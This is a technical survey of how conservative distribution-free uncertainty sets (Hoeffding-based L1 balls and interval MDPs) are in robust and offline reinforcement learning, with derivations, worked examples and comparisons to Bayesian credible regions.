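# Conservatism of distribution-free uncertainty sets in robust reinforcement learning

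## Robust planning from limited data and what counts as conservative

Robust reinforcement learning plans against the worst model in a set of plausible models, whereas ordinary planning uses a single estimated model. A larger set makes the plan more cautious. The set is usually sized with concentration inequalities, which bound how far an estimate from n samples can lie from the truth and hold for every distribution in a broad class. Such sets are called distribution-free because they need no prior beliefs about the environment and stay valid whatever its true probabilities are. They are often so large that the return they guarantee is too low to act on, so researchers have proposed several kinds of smaller set.

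### Planning from a fixed dataset

The underlying model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has S states and A actions. Taking action a in state s earns a reward r(s,a) and moves the process to a random next state with probabilities p(s,a). A policy π assigns an action to each state. Its return under transition probabilities P is the expected discounted sum of rewards,

ρ(π, P) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

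where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The value function v lists the same quantity for each starting state. For a known P it is the only solution of v = Tv, where T is the Bellman update

(Tv)(s) = r(s,π(s)) + γ p(s,π(s))ᵀv,

that is, the reward now plus the discounted average value of the next state.

Here P is unknown, and the planner has only a fixed log of past transitions, with no chance to experiment further. This setting is called batch or offline reinforcement learning, and it is common in medicine and agriculture, where trials are slow or dangerous. In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russell (2019) assume only that the rewards are known and that each recorded next state is drawn from the true probabilities. They assume nothing about the policy that produced the log.

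The obvious approach, treating the observed transition frequencies as the true probabilities and solving the resulting MDP, can produce a policy that performs much worse in use than estimated. An error in one state's transition probabilities affects the value estimates of every state that leads there, and with γ near 1 it accumulates over a long horizon. The planner also picks the actions with the highest estimated values, which are disproportionately those whose values are overestimated. The resulting shortfall can't be detected from the estimated return alone.

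### The robust MDP

A robust MDP replaces the single estimate with an ambiguity set 𝒫 of transition probabilities. The planner chooses a policy, an imagined adversary then chooses the worst member of the set, and the planner maximises what is left:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of ρ(π, P).

A typical ambiguity set is a ball around an estimated vector p̄(s,a), one ball for each state and action:

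𝒫(s,a) = { p : ‖p − p̄(s,a)‖₁ ≤ ψ(s,a) }.

The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between two probability vectors, so a radius of ψ lets the adversary shift up to ψ/2 of the probability from good successor states to bad ones. Much of the research on conservatism concerns how large ψ has to be and whether the uncertainty set should be a ball.

Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), prove that for an arbitrary uncertainty set, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The proof encodes the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a closed route through a graph can visit every vertex exactly once. Only one state gives a reward, so the adversary does best by keeping the process away from it for as long as possible, ideally by visiting every other state once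 first. This is possible only if the graph has such a route. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also describes the general planning problem as strongly NP-hard, for both convex and non-convex sets.

Optimal policies may also need randomness and memory, as a small example of Grand-Clément's shows. From a start state, action 1 leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad one, while action 2 does the same with probability 1 − p. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. Suppose the ambiguity set holds just two models, p = 0 and p = 1. The best policy without memory chooses each action with probability ½ at every visit and guarantees an expected return of ½γ/(1 − γ²), or about 2.37 when γ = 0.9. A policy that randomizes only on the first visit, then always plays the action which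 that first outcome shows to be good, guarantees about 4.29 out of a possible 4.74.

### Why rectangularity helps, and what it costs

Researchers escape most of this difficulty with one assumption. An ambiguity set is rectangular if the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, so that its choice at one pair places no restriction on its choice at any other. The whole problem then reduces to a local calculation, the robust Bellman update:

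(T̂v)(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s,a) of [ r(s,a) + γpᵀv ].

For each action, the planner finds the transition vector in the set that gives the lowest average next value, and then takes the action whose worst case is best. Finding this vector is quick when the set is an L1 ball, because the planner only has to sort the successor states by value and move probability from the highest-valued states to the lowest-valued one until the vector reaches the boundary of the ball.

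The update is a contraction, meaning that if two value functions differ by at most c in every state, their updates differ by at most γc. Repeating the update from any starting guess therefore converges to a unique robust value function v̂ with v̂ = T̂v̂, and each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) makes the same point using Bellman's optimality principle, which still holds under rectangularity and lets a robust form of value iteration find the optimal policy. That policy can be deterministic and depend only on the current state.

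Rectangularity is also nearly the weakest assumption under which this update works. Grand-Clément proves that, if the ambiguity set is compact, its convex hull must be rectangular for the update's fixed point to give the correct worst-case return for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor.

In the example above, an adversary that may choose separately for the two actions sends both of them to the bad state every time, and the guaranteed return drops from 2.37 to zero. No single value of p produces that behaviour, because one action must be good whenever the other is bad. Rectangularity discards this constraint, and tuning the radius cannot restore it. A milder version, s-rectangularity, keeps the states independent but lets the actions within a state depend on each other, which preserves the 2.37 in the example. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes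 and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) states that weaker forms of rectangularity make the robust return less conservative but harder to compute. Most work on data-driven sets accepts the stronger form. Petrik and Russell explicitly adopt it as a simple and practical model with well-known limits.

In what follows, "rectangular" without a prefix means separate choices for each state and action.

### Safe return estimates

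A worst-case return is useful only if it says something about the true model, P⋆. Petrik and Russell call a number ρ̃(π) a safe return estimate for the policy π if it lies at or below the true return with high probability:

P[ ρ̃(π) ≤ ρ(π, P⋆) ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here δ is the failure probability the user will tolerate, commonly 0.05. A low estimate is useful when it leads those responsible to collect more data or keep the existing policy. If the estimate is low only because the method is loose, they have no good reason to do either.

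The robust MDP yields a safe estimate under a condition that most of the later constructions rely on. Fix a policy π, and let T̂ and T now stand for the robust and the true update with the action held at π(s). Let v̂ and v be their fixed points. The claim is that if T̂v̂ ≤ Tv̂ in every state, then v̂ ≤ v in every state. Write M for the matrix of true transition probabilities under π. Then

v̂ − v = T̂v̂ − Tv ≤ Tv̂ − Tv = γM(v̂ − v).

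The entries of M are non-negative, so multiplying both sides by γM preserves the inequality. Doing this k times gives v̂ − v ≤ γᵏMᵏ(v̂ − v), and the right-hand side goes to zero as k grows. Hence v̂ ≤ v. (Petrik and Russell get there by inverting the matrix I − γM, which amounts to the same thing.)

The rewards appear on both sides of the condition and cancel, so what remains to check in each state, for the action a = π(s), is

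min over p in 𝒫(s,a) of pᵀv̂ ≤ p⋆(s,a)ᵀv̂.

If the ambiguity set contains the true vector p⋆(s,a), the worst-case value over the set cannot exceed the value at p⋆(s,a), because a minimum over a set is never higher than the value at one of its members. The standard approach is therefore to build a set that contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, so that the robust return is a lower bound on the true return with at least that probability. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, prove a version that does not need rectangularity. Whenever P⋆ lies in 𝒫, the worst return over 𝒫 is no higher than the return at P⋆ for every policy simultaneously. The guarantee therefore still holds when the planner chooses its policy using the same data that produced the set.

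Containing the true p⋆ is sufficient but not necessary for the inequality to hold. The inequality involves only one vector, v̂, so a set that misses p⋆ can still satisfy it if the set extends far enough in the direction in which v̂ decreases.

### Two readings of "with probability 1 − δ"

The definition of a safe estimate does not specify whether the dataset or the model is random. In the frequentist interpretation, the true model is fixed and the dataset is random, so if the data collection were repeated many times, the estimate would be too high in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions. The Bayesian interpretation conditions on the observed dataset and treats the model as random. It requires a prior over models, which is updated on the data, and the models for which the estimate is too high must have a total posterior probability of at most δ.

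An example from Petrik and Russell illustrates the difference. The true probabilities of moving to three states are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and ten recorded transitions split 3, 2 and 5. To check a frequentist claim, one would repeatedly draw ten new transitions from the true probabilities, rebuild the set each time and count the failures. To check a Bayesian claim, one keeps the recorded counts and combines them with a uniform prior, which gives a posterior with mean (0.31, 0.23, 0.46). One then draws probability vectors from that posterior and counts how many make the estimate fail.

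Neither the frequentist nor the Bayesian guarantee implies the other. A frequentist guarantee holds for every possible true model, however implausible, but it bounds the failure rate over repeated datasets rather than the probability of failure given the observed one. A Bayesian guarantee does bound that probability, but it depends on the prior. If the true model is drawn from the prior, either guarantee keeps the overall failure rate, across models and datasets, at or below δ. Simulations that draw the true model from the prior are therefore a favorable test for a Bayesian method, and several of the experiments in this literature do this.

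### The percentile criterion

Safety alone is easy to achieve, since a sufficiently pessimistic number is always safe. The planner wants the highest safe number, and a policy to go with it. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, made this the objective. In its Bayesian form, with P̃ a random model from the posterior, the percentile criterion is to

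maximise y over π and y, subject to P[ ρ(π, P̃) ≥ y ] ≥ 1 − δ.

For a fixed policy, the best y is a low quantile of the uncertain return, known in finance as the Value at Risk. Setting δ = 0 gives the worst case over the posterior, and δ = 0.5 gives the median.

Delage and Mannor showed that optimising this criterion exactly is NP-hard for general uncertainty in the parameters. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes their surrogate objective, whose solution approaches the percentile optimum at a rate of one over the square root of the amount of data. The surrogate is not convex either, but global search found useful solutions in practice. If the transitions are known and the uncertain rewards have a Gaussian prior, the original problem becomes a second-order cone program, which standard solvers handle efficiently.

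Rectangular robust MDPs offer the other way around the obstacle. If the uncertainty set contains the true model with posterior probability 1 − δ, the robust return is a lower bound on the percentile optimum y⋆. The main question is how far below y⋆ it falls.

*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which one action leads to three terminal states with rewards 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior over the three probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution (the standard distribution over probability vectors) with parameters 10, 10 and 1, and δ is 0.2. The standard construction takes an L1 ball around the posterior mean, large enough to contain 80% of 100 posterior samples, which gives a radius of 0.277. Within this ball, the adversary can raise the probability of the bad outcome from under 0.05 to 0.18, which leaves a guaranteed reward of 0.025.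 Under the posterior, the probability of the bad outcome is below 0.077 with probability 0.8, so the exact percentile value is 0.25 − 1.25 × 0.077, or about 0.153, roughly six times what the ball guarantees.

In 2021, Behzadian and colleagues used the same posterior and rewards to compare two ambiguity sets of about the same volume, each just large enough to hold 80% of the posterior samples. One guaranteed −0.06 and the other 0.16, so a set's volume is a poor guide to how conservative it is. The second figure is slightly more than 0.153, and no set with true 80% coverage could guarantee that much, so it presumably reflects sampling error or rounding.

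### Measuring conservatism

Two quantities do better. One is the gap between the guaranteed return and the return that was achievable, meaning the true return of the policy that is optimal under P⋆. Petrik and Russell report it as the regret of the estimate. It has two parts, which are worth keeping apart:

gap = (best true return − true return of the robust policy) + (true return of the robust policy − guarantee).

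The first bracket is the return actually lost because caution led to a worse policy. The second is pessimism about a policy that may be good. The three-outcome example had only one action, so the entire loss was in the second bracket. Such pessimism can still do harm, because a low guarantee can keep a good policy from ever being used.

The other quantity is the violation rate, the share of trials in which the guarantee exceeds the policy's true return. A user who sets δ = 0.05 accepts violations in up to 5% of trials. A method with a much lower violation rate is more cautious than the user required, and its guarantee is usually lower as a result.

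The gap and the violation rate need to be read together, as Petrik and Russell's 2019 experiments illustrate. They used a deliberately tiny problem, a single update with five possible next states worth 1 to 5, with a uniform prior and 200 simulated datasets at each sample size. Planning with the average model and no ambiguity set gave the smallest gap of any method tested, but its violation rate was too high to offer meaningful safety. At the other extreme, the sets from concentration inequalities and the Bayesian credible regions (sets that hold a stated share of the posterior) violated the guarantee in 0% of trials, where 5% was allowed.

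The true rate may not be zero, but seeing no violations in 200 trials rules out anything much above 1.5% at 95% confidence, which is well below 5%. The same paper reports 100 repetitions on RiverSwim, a small benchmark MDP, again with no violations from any robust method, including its own least conservative one. By the same reasoning, the true rate there is unlikely to exceed 3%. The violation rate is therefore below δ, and it stays below δ when the problem has more than one step.

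### Estimation error and changed environments

All of this concerns uncertainty sets whose size reflects estimation error. The data come from a fixed environment, and the set is needed because the data are finite. Its radius shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows.

A large neighbouring literature uses the same mathematics for a different purpose. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, study sets that contain every model within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution departs from another) of a nominal model. The aim is a policy that holds up when deployment differs from training, for instance because a simulator was inaccurate or conditions have shifted. The radius is an input to the problem. Estimation error enters separately, as the number of samples needed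 to come within ε of the best robust policy for that radius, and even unlimited data would leave the set as large as before. It can be very large. Once the radius reaches log(1/q), where q is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model, the adversary can send the process to any reachable successor with certainty. With q = 0.05 that happens at a radius of about 3. (Their papers write δ for this radius, which has nothing to do with the failure probability δ used here.)

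The meaning of "conservative" depends on the purpose of the uncertainty set. If a designer picks the radius by hand, there is no promised failure rate to compare the violation rate with, so calling the set too large can only mean that the designer allowed for too big a change. If the set is meant to cover estimation error, the data and the chosen δ determine how low the guaranteed return needs to be. Anything lower is unnecessary for the stated guarantee, even if the slack sometimes also protects against a changed environment.

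## The case for confidence regions built from concentration inequalities

The most direct way to size an ambiguity set is to bound how far the observed transition frequencies can plausibly lie from the true probabilities, and to use that bound as the set's radius. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018) describes such error bounds as common in reinforcement learning, although it argues for an alternative. The standard set is an L1 ball around the observed frequencies. Its radius follows from Hoeffding's inequality and two uses of the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities.

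### Deriving the L1 set

Take one state s and action a with n recorded transitions, and let p̄ be the vector of observed frequencies. Fix a subset Q of the S possible next states before looking at the data. Each transition either lands in Q or misses it, so the frequency p̄(Q) is an average of n independent zero-one variables whose mean is the true probability p⋆(Q). Hoeffding's inequality, in the one-sided form that *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses, limits how far such an average can stray:

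P[ p̄(Q) − p⋆(Q) ≥ t ] ≤ exp(−2nt²).

With 100 transitions, the chance of overshooting by 0.1 is at most 0.135, and by 0.2 at most 0.0003. The bound doesn't depend on p⋆, so it is distribution-free.

The next step connects subsets to the L1 distance. Both vectors sum to one, so any excess of p̄ over p⋆ on some states equals its shortfall on the others. The L1 distance counts both, hence

‖p̄ − p⋆‖₁ = 2 max over Q of [ p̄(Q) − p⋆(Q) ].

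The maximum occurs at the subset of states whose frequencies exceed their true probabilities. Nobody knows in advance which subset that will be, so the bound has to cover them all. There are 2^S subsets, but the empty set and the full set never deviate, which leaves 2^S − 2. The L1 distance can reach ψ only if some subset deviates by at least ψ/2. Putting t = ψ/2 into Hoeffding's inequality and adding up over the subsets gives

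P[ ‖p̄ − p⋆‖₁ ≥ ψ ] ≤ (2^S − 2) exp(−nψ²/2).

Weissman and colleagues published a bound of this type in 2003. The shorter proof used here is from Petrik and Russell, who note that it gives a slightly coarser bound.

One ball is not enough, because the robust return depends on every state and action. There are SA pairs, so a second union bound allows each of them a failure probability of δ/(SA). Setting the right-hand side equal to that, rounding 2^S − 2 up to 2^S and solving for ψ yields

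ψ = √( (2/n) log( S A 2^S / δ ) ),

where log is the natural logarithm and each pair has its own n. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, give the radius in this form.

### One event covers every policy

Write v̂(π) for the robust value function of a policy π over these balls and v(π) for its true value function. Petrik and Russell prove that, whatever the true model P⋆ is,

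P[ v̂(π) ≤ v(π) for all policies π ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over repeated datasets and the inequality holds in every state.

Whenever the set contains P⋆, the bounds for all policies hold at once, so a manager can overrule the planner afterwards and still have a valid bound for the substitute policy. If each policy's bound could instead fail on a different 5% of datasets, a planner who searched thousands of policies for the highest bound would tend to pick one whose bound had failed.

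Whether the set contains P⋆ doesn't depend on the rewards or the discount factor. If the organisation later changes the rewards, it can solve the robust MDP again with the old set, and the new lower bounds hold at the same confidence level.

### How much data the radius requires

For a problem with S = 6, A = 2 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(12 × 64 / 0.05) = ln(15,360), or about 9.64. With 100 samples per pair, the radius is √(0.02 × 9.64), or about 0.44. The table compares this with a larger problem.

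| | S = 6, A = 2 | S = 50, A = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Radius at n = 100 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Samples per pair for a radius of 0.1 | about 1,930 | about 8,600 |
| Samples over all pairs for a radius of 0.1 | about 23,000 | about 2.2 million |
| Radius at n = 100 with δ = 0.001 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

The L1 distance between two probability vectors is at most 2, and it equals 2 when they have no state in common. A radius of 0.93 therefore lets the adversary redirect almost half of the probability at every step. In the larger problem, the radius exceeds 2 when there are 21 or fewer samples per pair, so the set contains every probability vector.

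The number of states accounts for most of the sample requirement. The logarithm equals S log 2 + log(SA/δ), and in the larger problem the first term contributes 34.7 of the 43.2. For a fixed radius, the samples needed per state-action pair grow roughly in proportion to S. The number of pairs also grows with S, so the whole dataset has to grow roughly quadratically in S.

Higher confidence, on the other hand, requires relatively little extra data. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 makes the permitted failure rate fifty times smaller, but keeping the same radius takes only 9% more data in the larger problem and about 40% more in the smaller one. This suits a user who can't accept more than one failure in a thousand.

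The effect of even a small radius accumulates over time. Petrik and colleagues show that a planner who trusts the estimated model loses at most 2γRψ/(1 − γ)² in return, where R is the largest absolute reward and ψ the largest radius. With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and ψ = 0.1, the bound is 18. Returns in such a problem lie between −10 and 10, so no policy could lose more than 20 anyway. The formula covers the worst possible MDP, and solving the robust MDP for the actual data can give a much better bound.

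Knowing a problem's structure can reduce the data needed without adding a prior. Petrik and colleagues study an energy-trading problem in which an operator buys and sells electricity using a battery. The physics of the battery is well understood, so the only unknown transitions are those between ten price levels, and they don't depend on the operator's actions. The formula then applies to ten balls over ten states, and a radius of 0.1 requires about 2,450 observations per price level, even though the full model has 1,000 state-action pairs.

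### Why some users prefer to do without a prior

A Bayesian guarantee is persuasive only to people who accept its prior. If a manufacturer and a regulator disagree about how likely a device is to fail in some rare state, they could reach different Bayesian guarantees from the same log, and no calculation would settle which one to use. The L1 radius doesn't depend on either party's beliefs, so they can agree on it while still disagreeing about the device. Petrik and Russell, who favour Bayesian sets, acknowledge two drawbacks of these sets, the need for a prior and heavier computation.

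The guarantee also holds at every sample size. Petrik and Russell object that sets built from all the models above a chosen likelihood level require complex modelling and give no finite-sample guarantee. With little data, the L1 set may be too large to be useful, but it still excludes the true model in at most a fraction δ of datasets.

The result is also straightforward to check, because an auditor who has the transition counts needs only S, A and δ to recompute every radius, and can then solve the robust MDP independently. Petrik and Russell's credible regions have no closed-form radius, and in their experiments they estimate each one from 1,000 posterior draws. An auditor can repeat that calculation, but would also have to examine the prior, the sampler and the sampling error.

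These advantages depend on assumptions about the states and the samples. The formula needs a known, finite list of possible next states. Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer point out that, without structural assumptions, no distribution-free bound in total variation (half the L1 distance) exists for distributions that may have infinitely many outcomes. The samples must also be independent draws from an unchanging environment. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) leaves Hoeffding-based sets out of its experiments on changing environments because the guarantee becomes meaningless once the probabilities change.

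Making the set smaller can also easily void the guarantee. When Petrik and Russell tested Hoeffding sets, they assumed that any next state missing from the data was impossible. A real transition with a probability of 1% has about a 37% chance of being absent from 100 samples, and the modified set then can't contain the true model. The zero violation rates they report for Hoeffding sets therefore come from sets smaller than the theorem requires, so the theorem doesn't cover the sets they tested. These rates make it even more likely that the full sets are larger than necessary for those problems.

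### Deciding whether to replace an existing policy

An organisation considering a new policy usually has one in use already. Petrik and colleagues call a new policy safe if its true return is at least as high as that of this baseline, π_B. The standard procedure solves the robust MDP over the L1 set and adopts the resulting policy π only if

min over P in 𝒫 of ρ(π, P) > max over P in 𝒫 of ρ(π_B, P).

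Otherwise it keeps the baseline. Whenever the set contains P⋆, the left side is a lower bound on the new policy's return and the right side is an upper bound on the baseline's. The organisation therefore adopts a worse policy with probability at most δ. Both bounds depend on the same event, so comparing them adds no further failure probability.

This test can reject a policy that is better in every plausible model. Petrik and colleagues give an example with two states, one whose transitions are known exactly and one whose transitions are very uncertain. The baseline takes an inferior action in the first state, and both policies then face the same uncertainty in the second. The test keeps the baseline because the optimal policy's worst return is −9 and the baseline's best is +10. But the optimal policy returns 1 more than the baseline whether the uncertain state turns out well (11 versus 10)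 or badly (−9 versus −10).

Their remedy is to maximise the worst-case difference,

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of [ ρ(π, P) − ρ(π_B, P) ],

so that both policies face the same model. The result is never negative, because the planner can always choose the baseline itself. In the example it selects the optimal policy, and it does so with the original ambiguity set. Some of the caution usually blamed on the size of concentration sets thus comes from how planners use them, and a defender of these sets can fairly point to that.

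Optimizing the new objective is NP-hard, however, even when the set is rectangular, and the best policy may have to be randomized. In another of their examples, one action improves on the baseline by 1 under the first model and by 0 under the second, and the other action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees any improvement, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected improvement of ½.

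Petrik and colleagues make the problem solvable in polynomial time by treating the transitions under the baseline's actions as known exactly. They argue that this is reasonable because the data often come from running the baseline. However, the smaller set may not contain P⋆, so the original safety proof no longer applies. On a simulated grid representing customers' interactions with a website, averaged over 40 runs, the method did much better than the standard test when data were scarce, because it kept the baseline's action wherever the model was poor. Planning with the estimated model alone could do significantly worse than the baseline. A random policy had collected the data for this test, so the method worked even when the data didn't come from the baseline. In the energy-trading problem it was the best method in most cases, but that result averages only five runs.

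### Learning interval MDPs

Researchers in formal verification, who check whether a system meets its specification, apply the same reasoning with intervals in place of balls. An interval MDP sets a lower and an upper limit on each transition probability, and the adversary may choose any probability vector within those limits. The usual goal is a probably approximately correct (PAC) result, a value within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ.

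For a single transition, the subset Q contains just one next state. The two-sided Hoeffding inequality gives an interval around the observed frequency with half-width √(log(2/η)/(2n)), where η is the allowed failure probability for that transition. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) sets η to δ divided by the number of state-action-state triples, S²A. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals then contain the true transition probabilities, and a policy's worst-case value in the interval model is a lower bound on its true performance. In the problem with six states, two actions and 100 samples per pair, the half-width is about 0.20. The L1 ball lets the adversary move a total probability of 0.22, whereas the intervals can allow up to 0.60, because three probabilities may each fall by 0.20 while the other three rise. With only two possible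 next states, the two sets are nearly the same.

A reader can easily check a Hoeffding interval formula, and doing so reveals an error in *Robust Anytime Learning*. The printed formula divides the half-width by the number of transitions, when it should divide only the failure probability η inside the logarithm. The resulting intervals are far narrower than Hoeffding's inequality supports. If the software follows the printed formula, the experiments provide little evidence about properly sized Hoeffding intervals. Either way, they show that policies computed from a single estimated model often did worse than that model predicted.

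The Hoeffding step can be replaced. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) divides the failure probability among the uncertain transitions in the same way but uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are typically tighter. Schnitzer and colleagues add structural knowledge. In their example, a Mars rover communicates over two unreliable channels, and the chance of success at each position is a known weighted sum of the channels' unknown reliabilities. Each interval then restricts the same two numbers, so data from one position also narrow the possibilities at the others. The resulting set is much tighter and still needs no prior, but it is not rectangular, and the planner has to solve a rectangular approximation that contains it.

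Much of this work collects data in rounds and stops when the guaranteed range is narrow enough. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, show that most such methods have flawed correctness proofs, because they allow the full failure probability in every round. An interval that is valid at a sample size fixed in advance may not be valid at one chosen after seeing the results. If the interval's width shrinks like 1/√n, an analyst who keeps sampling will, with probability one, eventually reach a sample size at which the interval excludes the true value.

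Offline planning has the same problem when someone responds to a disappointing guarantee by gathering more data and recomputing it. The L1 set's guarantee holds for any policy chosen later, but it doesn't cover using the results to decide when to stop gathering data. If the round sizes are fixed in advance, a simple fix is to allow a failure probability of δ/2 in the first round, δ/4 in the second, and so on. By the tenth round, this makes the radius about 8% larger in the 50-state problem and 31% larger in the six-state one.

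Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously and still need no prior. Their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best. Part of that gain comes from a new test that works directly on values and from interleaving sampling with planning, rather than from the change of intervals.

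## Why these regions come out larger than the guarantee needs

The radius of an L1 set includes several allowances, and a sharper inequality can reduce only some of them. In the 50-state problem with 100 samples per state-action pair and δ = 0.05, the logarithm in the radius is 43.2, of which 34.7 comes from the subsets of next states, 5.5 from the 250 state-action pairs and 3.0 from the confidence level.

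With a radius of ψ, the adversary can move at most ψ/2 of the probability, so the expected next value falls by at most ψ/2 times the range of v (its highest value minus its lowest). The radius in this problem is 0.93, so the loss can reach 0.46 of that range at every step.

### Covering every subset of next states

Suppose the planner had fixed v before seeing any data. The values of the recorded next states would then be independent numbers within a known range, and Hoeffding's inequality would apply directly to their average:

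P[ p̄ᵀv − p⋆ᵀv ≥ t · range(v) ] ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ/(SA) gives t = √(log(SA/δ)/(2n)), or about 0.21. The L1 set protects all value functions at once, so its ψ/2 is the same expression with an extra factor of 2^S inside the logarithm to account for the subsets. This factor alone raises the loss from 0.21 to 0.46.

A planner normally computes v from the data, so the figure of 0.21 can't be used without further argument. Petrik and Russell consider an intermediate case where the planner knows in advance how the states rank by value. In inventory management, for example, more stock may never be worse. The adversary then always moves probability down the same ranking, and the only subsets that matter are those made up of all the states below some point in it. There are fewer than S of these. With S in place of 2^S, the logarithm drops to 12.4 and the loss to 0.25. Petrik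 and Russell call the assumption restrictive, and the algorithm also has to enforce the ranking.

The paper states this result as a bound on the L1 distance itself, which can't be right. If the true probabilities are spread evenly over 50 next states, the frequencies from 100 samples lie at an average L1 distance of about 0.54 from the truth. The new radius is only 0.50, so the ball usually misses the true vector. The proof does support the claim needed for safety, that the worst value over the smaller ball is a valid lower bound whenever v follows the ranking.

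The same example shows that the original radius is not very loose as a bound on the L1 distance. Under a normal approximation, the distance exceeds 0.75 with probability δ/(SA). A fixed-radius ball around the frequencies therefore needs a radius of at least about 0.75 to be valid for every distribution, so its one-step loss can't be much below 0.37. Most of the difference between 0.46 and 0.21 comes from requiring the set to contain the whole vector, so a better proof of the L1 bound would not remove it.

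The 2^S term is much more wasteful when few transitions are possible. If the planner knows that each action can lead to only five particular states, the term drops from 2⁵⁰ to 2⁵ and the loss falls to 0.24. The planner can't establish that restriction from the logged data alone.

### Covering every state and action

The union bound over state-action pairs adds their failure probabilities as if no two failures ever happened together. If the errors at the 250 pairs are independent, correcting for the overlap raises the failure probability allowed at each pair only from 0.0002 to 0.000205, which reduces the radius by far less than 1%. The correction would help more if the same data served many pairs, because their bounds would then tend to fail together.

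Requiring all 250 bounds to hold adds more to the loss than ignoring the overlap does. A deterministic policy uses only 50 of the state-action pairs, so *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* sets the failure probability at δ/S per state, which would reduce the loss from 0.21 to 0.19. This works for a Bayesian guarantee because the policy is fixed once the dataset is given. For a frequentist guarantee, the chosen policy varies with the dataset, so the simple argument must also cover actions the planner might have chosen.

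The table shows how the loss shrinks as the bound covers less. All rows use Hoeffding's inequality with 100 samples per pair.

| What the bound covers | Logarithm | One-step loss, as a share of the range of v |
|---|---|---|
| Every value function, all 250 pairs | 43.2 | 0.46 |
| Value functions with a known ranking, all 250 pairs | 12.4 | 0.25 |
| One value function fixed in advance, all 250 pairs | 8.5 | 0.21 |
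| One value function, the 50 pairs of one policy | 6.9 | 0.19 |
| One value function, a single pair | 3.0 | 0.12 |

The last row is only a reference point, since a bound at one pair says nothing about the rest of the problem.

### Assuming the largest possible variance

Hoeffding's inequality has to hold even when the next state is equally likely to have the highest or the lowest value. The standard deviation of the next state's value is then half the range, the largest it can be. With plenty of data, a bound only needs a width proportional to the actual standard deviation σ, so Hoeffding's width is too large by a factor of about range(v)/(2σ).

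If the next values are spread uniformly over the range, their standard deviation σ is 0.29 of the range, and the loss falls from 0.21 to about 0.12. For an action that reaches the best state 95% of the time and the worst state otherwise, the loss falls to about 0.09. Variance-aware bounds can achieve part of this reduction without a prior, although they include an extra term when samples are few.

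### Accumulation over the horizon

A one-step loss recurs at every step. If the adversary lowers the expected next value by ε in every state, the guaranteed return is γε/(1 − γ) below the return in the estimated model, or 9ε below it when γ = 0.9. A one-step loss of 0.46 times the range of the robust value function therefore becomes a total loss of 4.2 times that range, and a one-step loss of 0.21 times the range becomes 1.9 times.

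Much of this accumulation can reflect real uncertainty, because the true model doesn't change between steps and an error in the estimate recurs every time the process visits the state. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks and nothing afterwards, with γ = 0.99. A log of 100 working steps contains one breakdown, so the estimated breakdown probability is 1% and the estimated return is about 50. The exact binomial 95% upper limit on that probability is 4.7%, which gives a return of 17.8. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 13.2% and a guaranteed return of 7.1. Most of the drop from 50 to 7.1 reflects the shortage of data, and the remaining 10.7 is slack from Hoeffding's variance assumption.

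The published bounds on the loss also contain the factor 1/(1 − γ), but they can exaggerate. Behzadian and colleagues prove that the robust return falls short of the percentile optimum y⋆ by at most

(1/(1 − γ)) × (largest span over all states and actions).

The span measures the difference between the best and worst members of the set, so for an L1 ball it can be twice the loss from the centre. With a radius of 0.93 and γ = 0.9, the bound can exceed eight times the range of the value function. The bound also uses the largest span over all states, even if it occurs at a state the policy almost never visits. Solving the robust MDP avoids this because it weights each state's loss by how often the process reaches that state in the worst-case model.

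### What Bayesian regions have in common with them

The variance assumption is specific to concentration inequalities such as Hoeffding's. The width of a Bayesian credible region depends on the posterior, which is narrow when the recorded outcomes rarely vary. The other sources of slack can affect any rectangular region that must contain the true model, whatever method produced it.

This includes the growth with the number of states. *Percentile Criterion Optimization* proves that when there is enough data for the posterior to be nearly normal, every credible region extends too far in at least one direction. There it reaches at least

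√(χ²(S − 1, 1 − α)) / Φ⁻¹(1 − α)

times as far as a set that protects each value function separately. The numerator is the square root of the 1 − α quantile of a chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom, and the denominator is the same quantile of a standard normal distribution. For a fixed α the ratio grows like √S. With S = 50 and α = δ/(SA), it is about 2.7, similar to the factor of 2.25 that the subsets add to the Hoeffding set.

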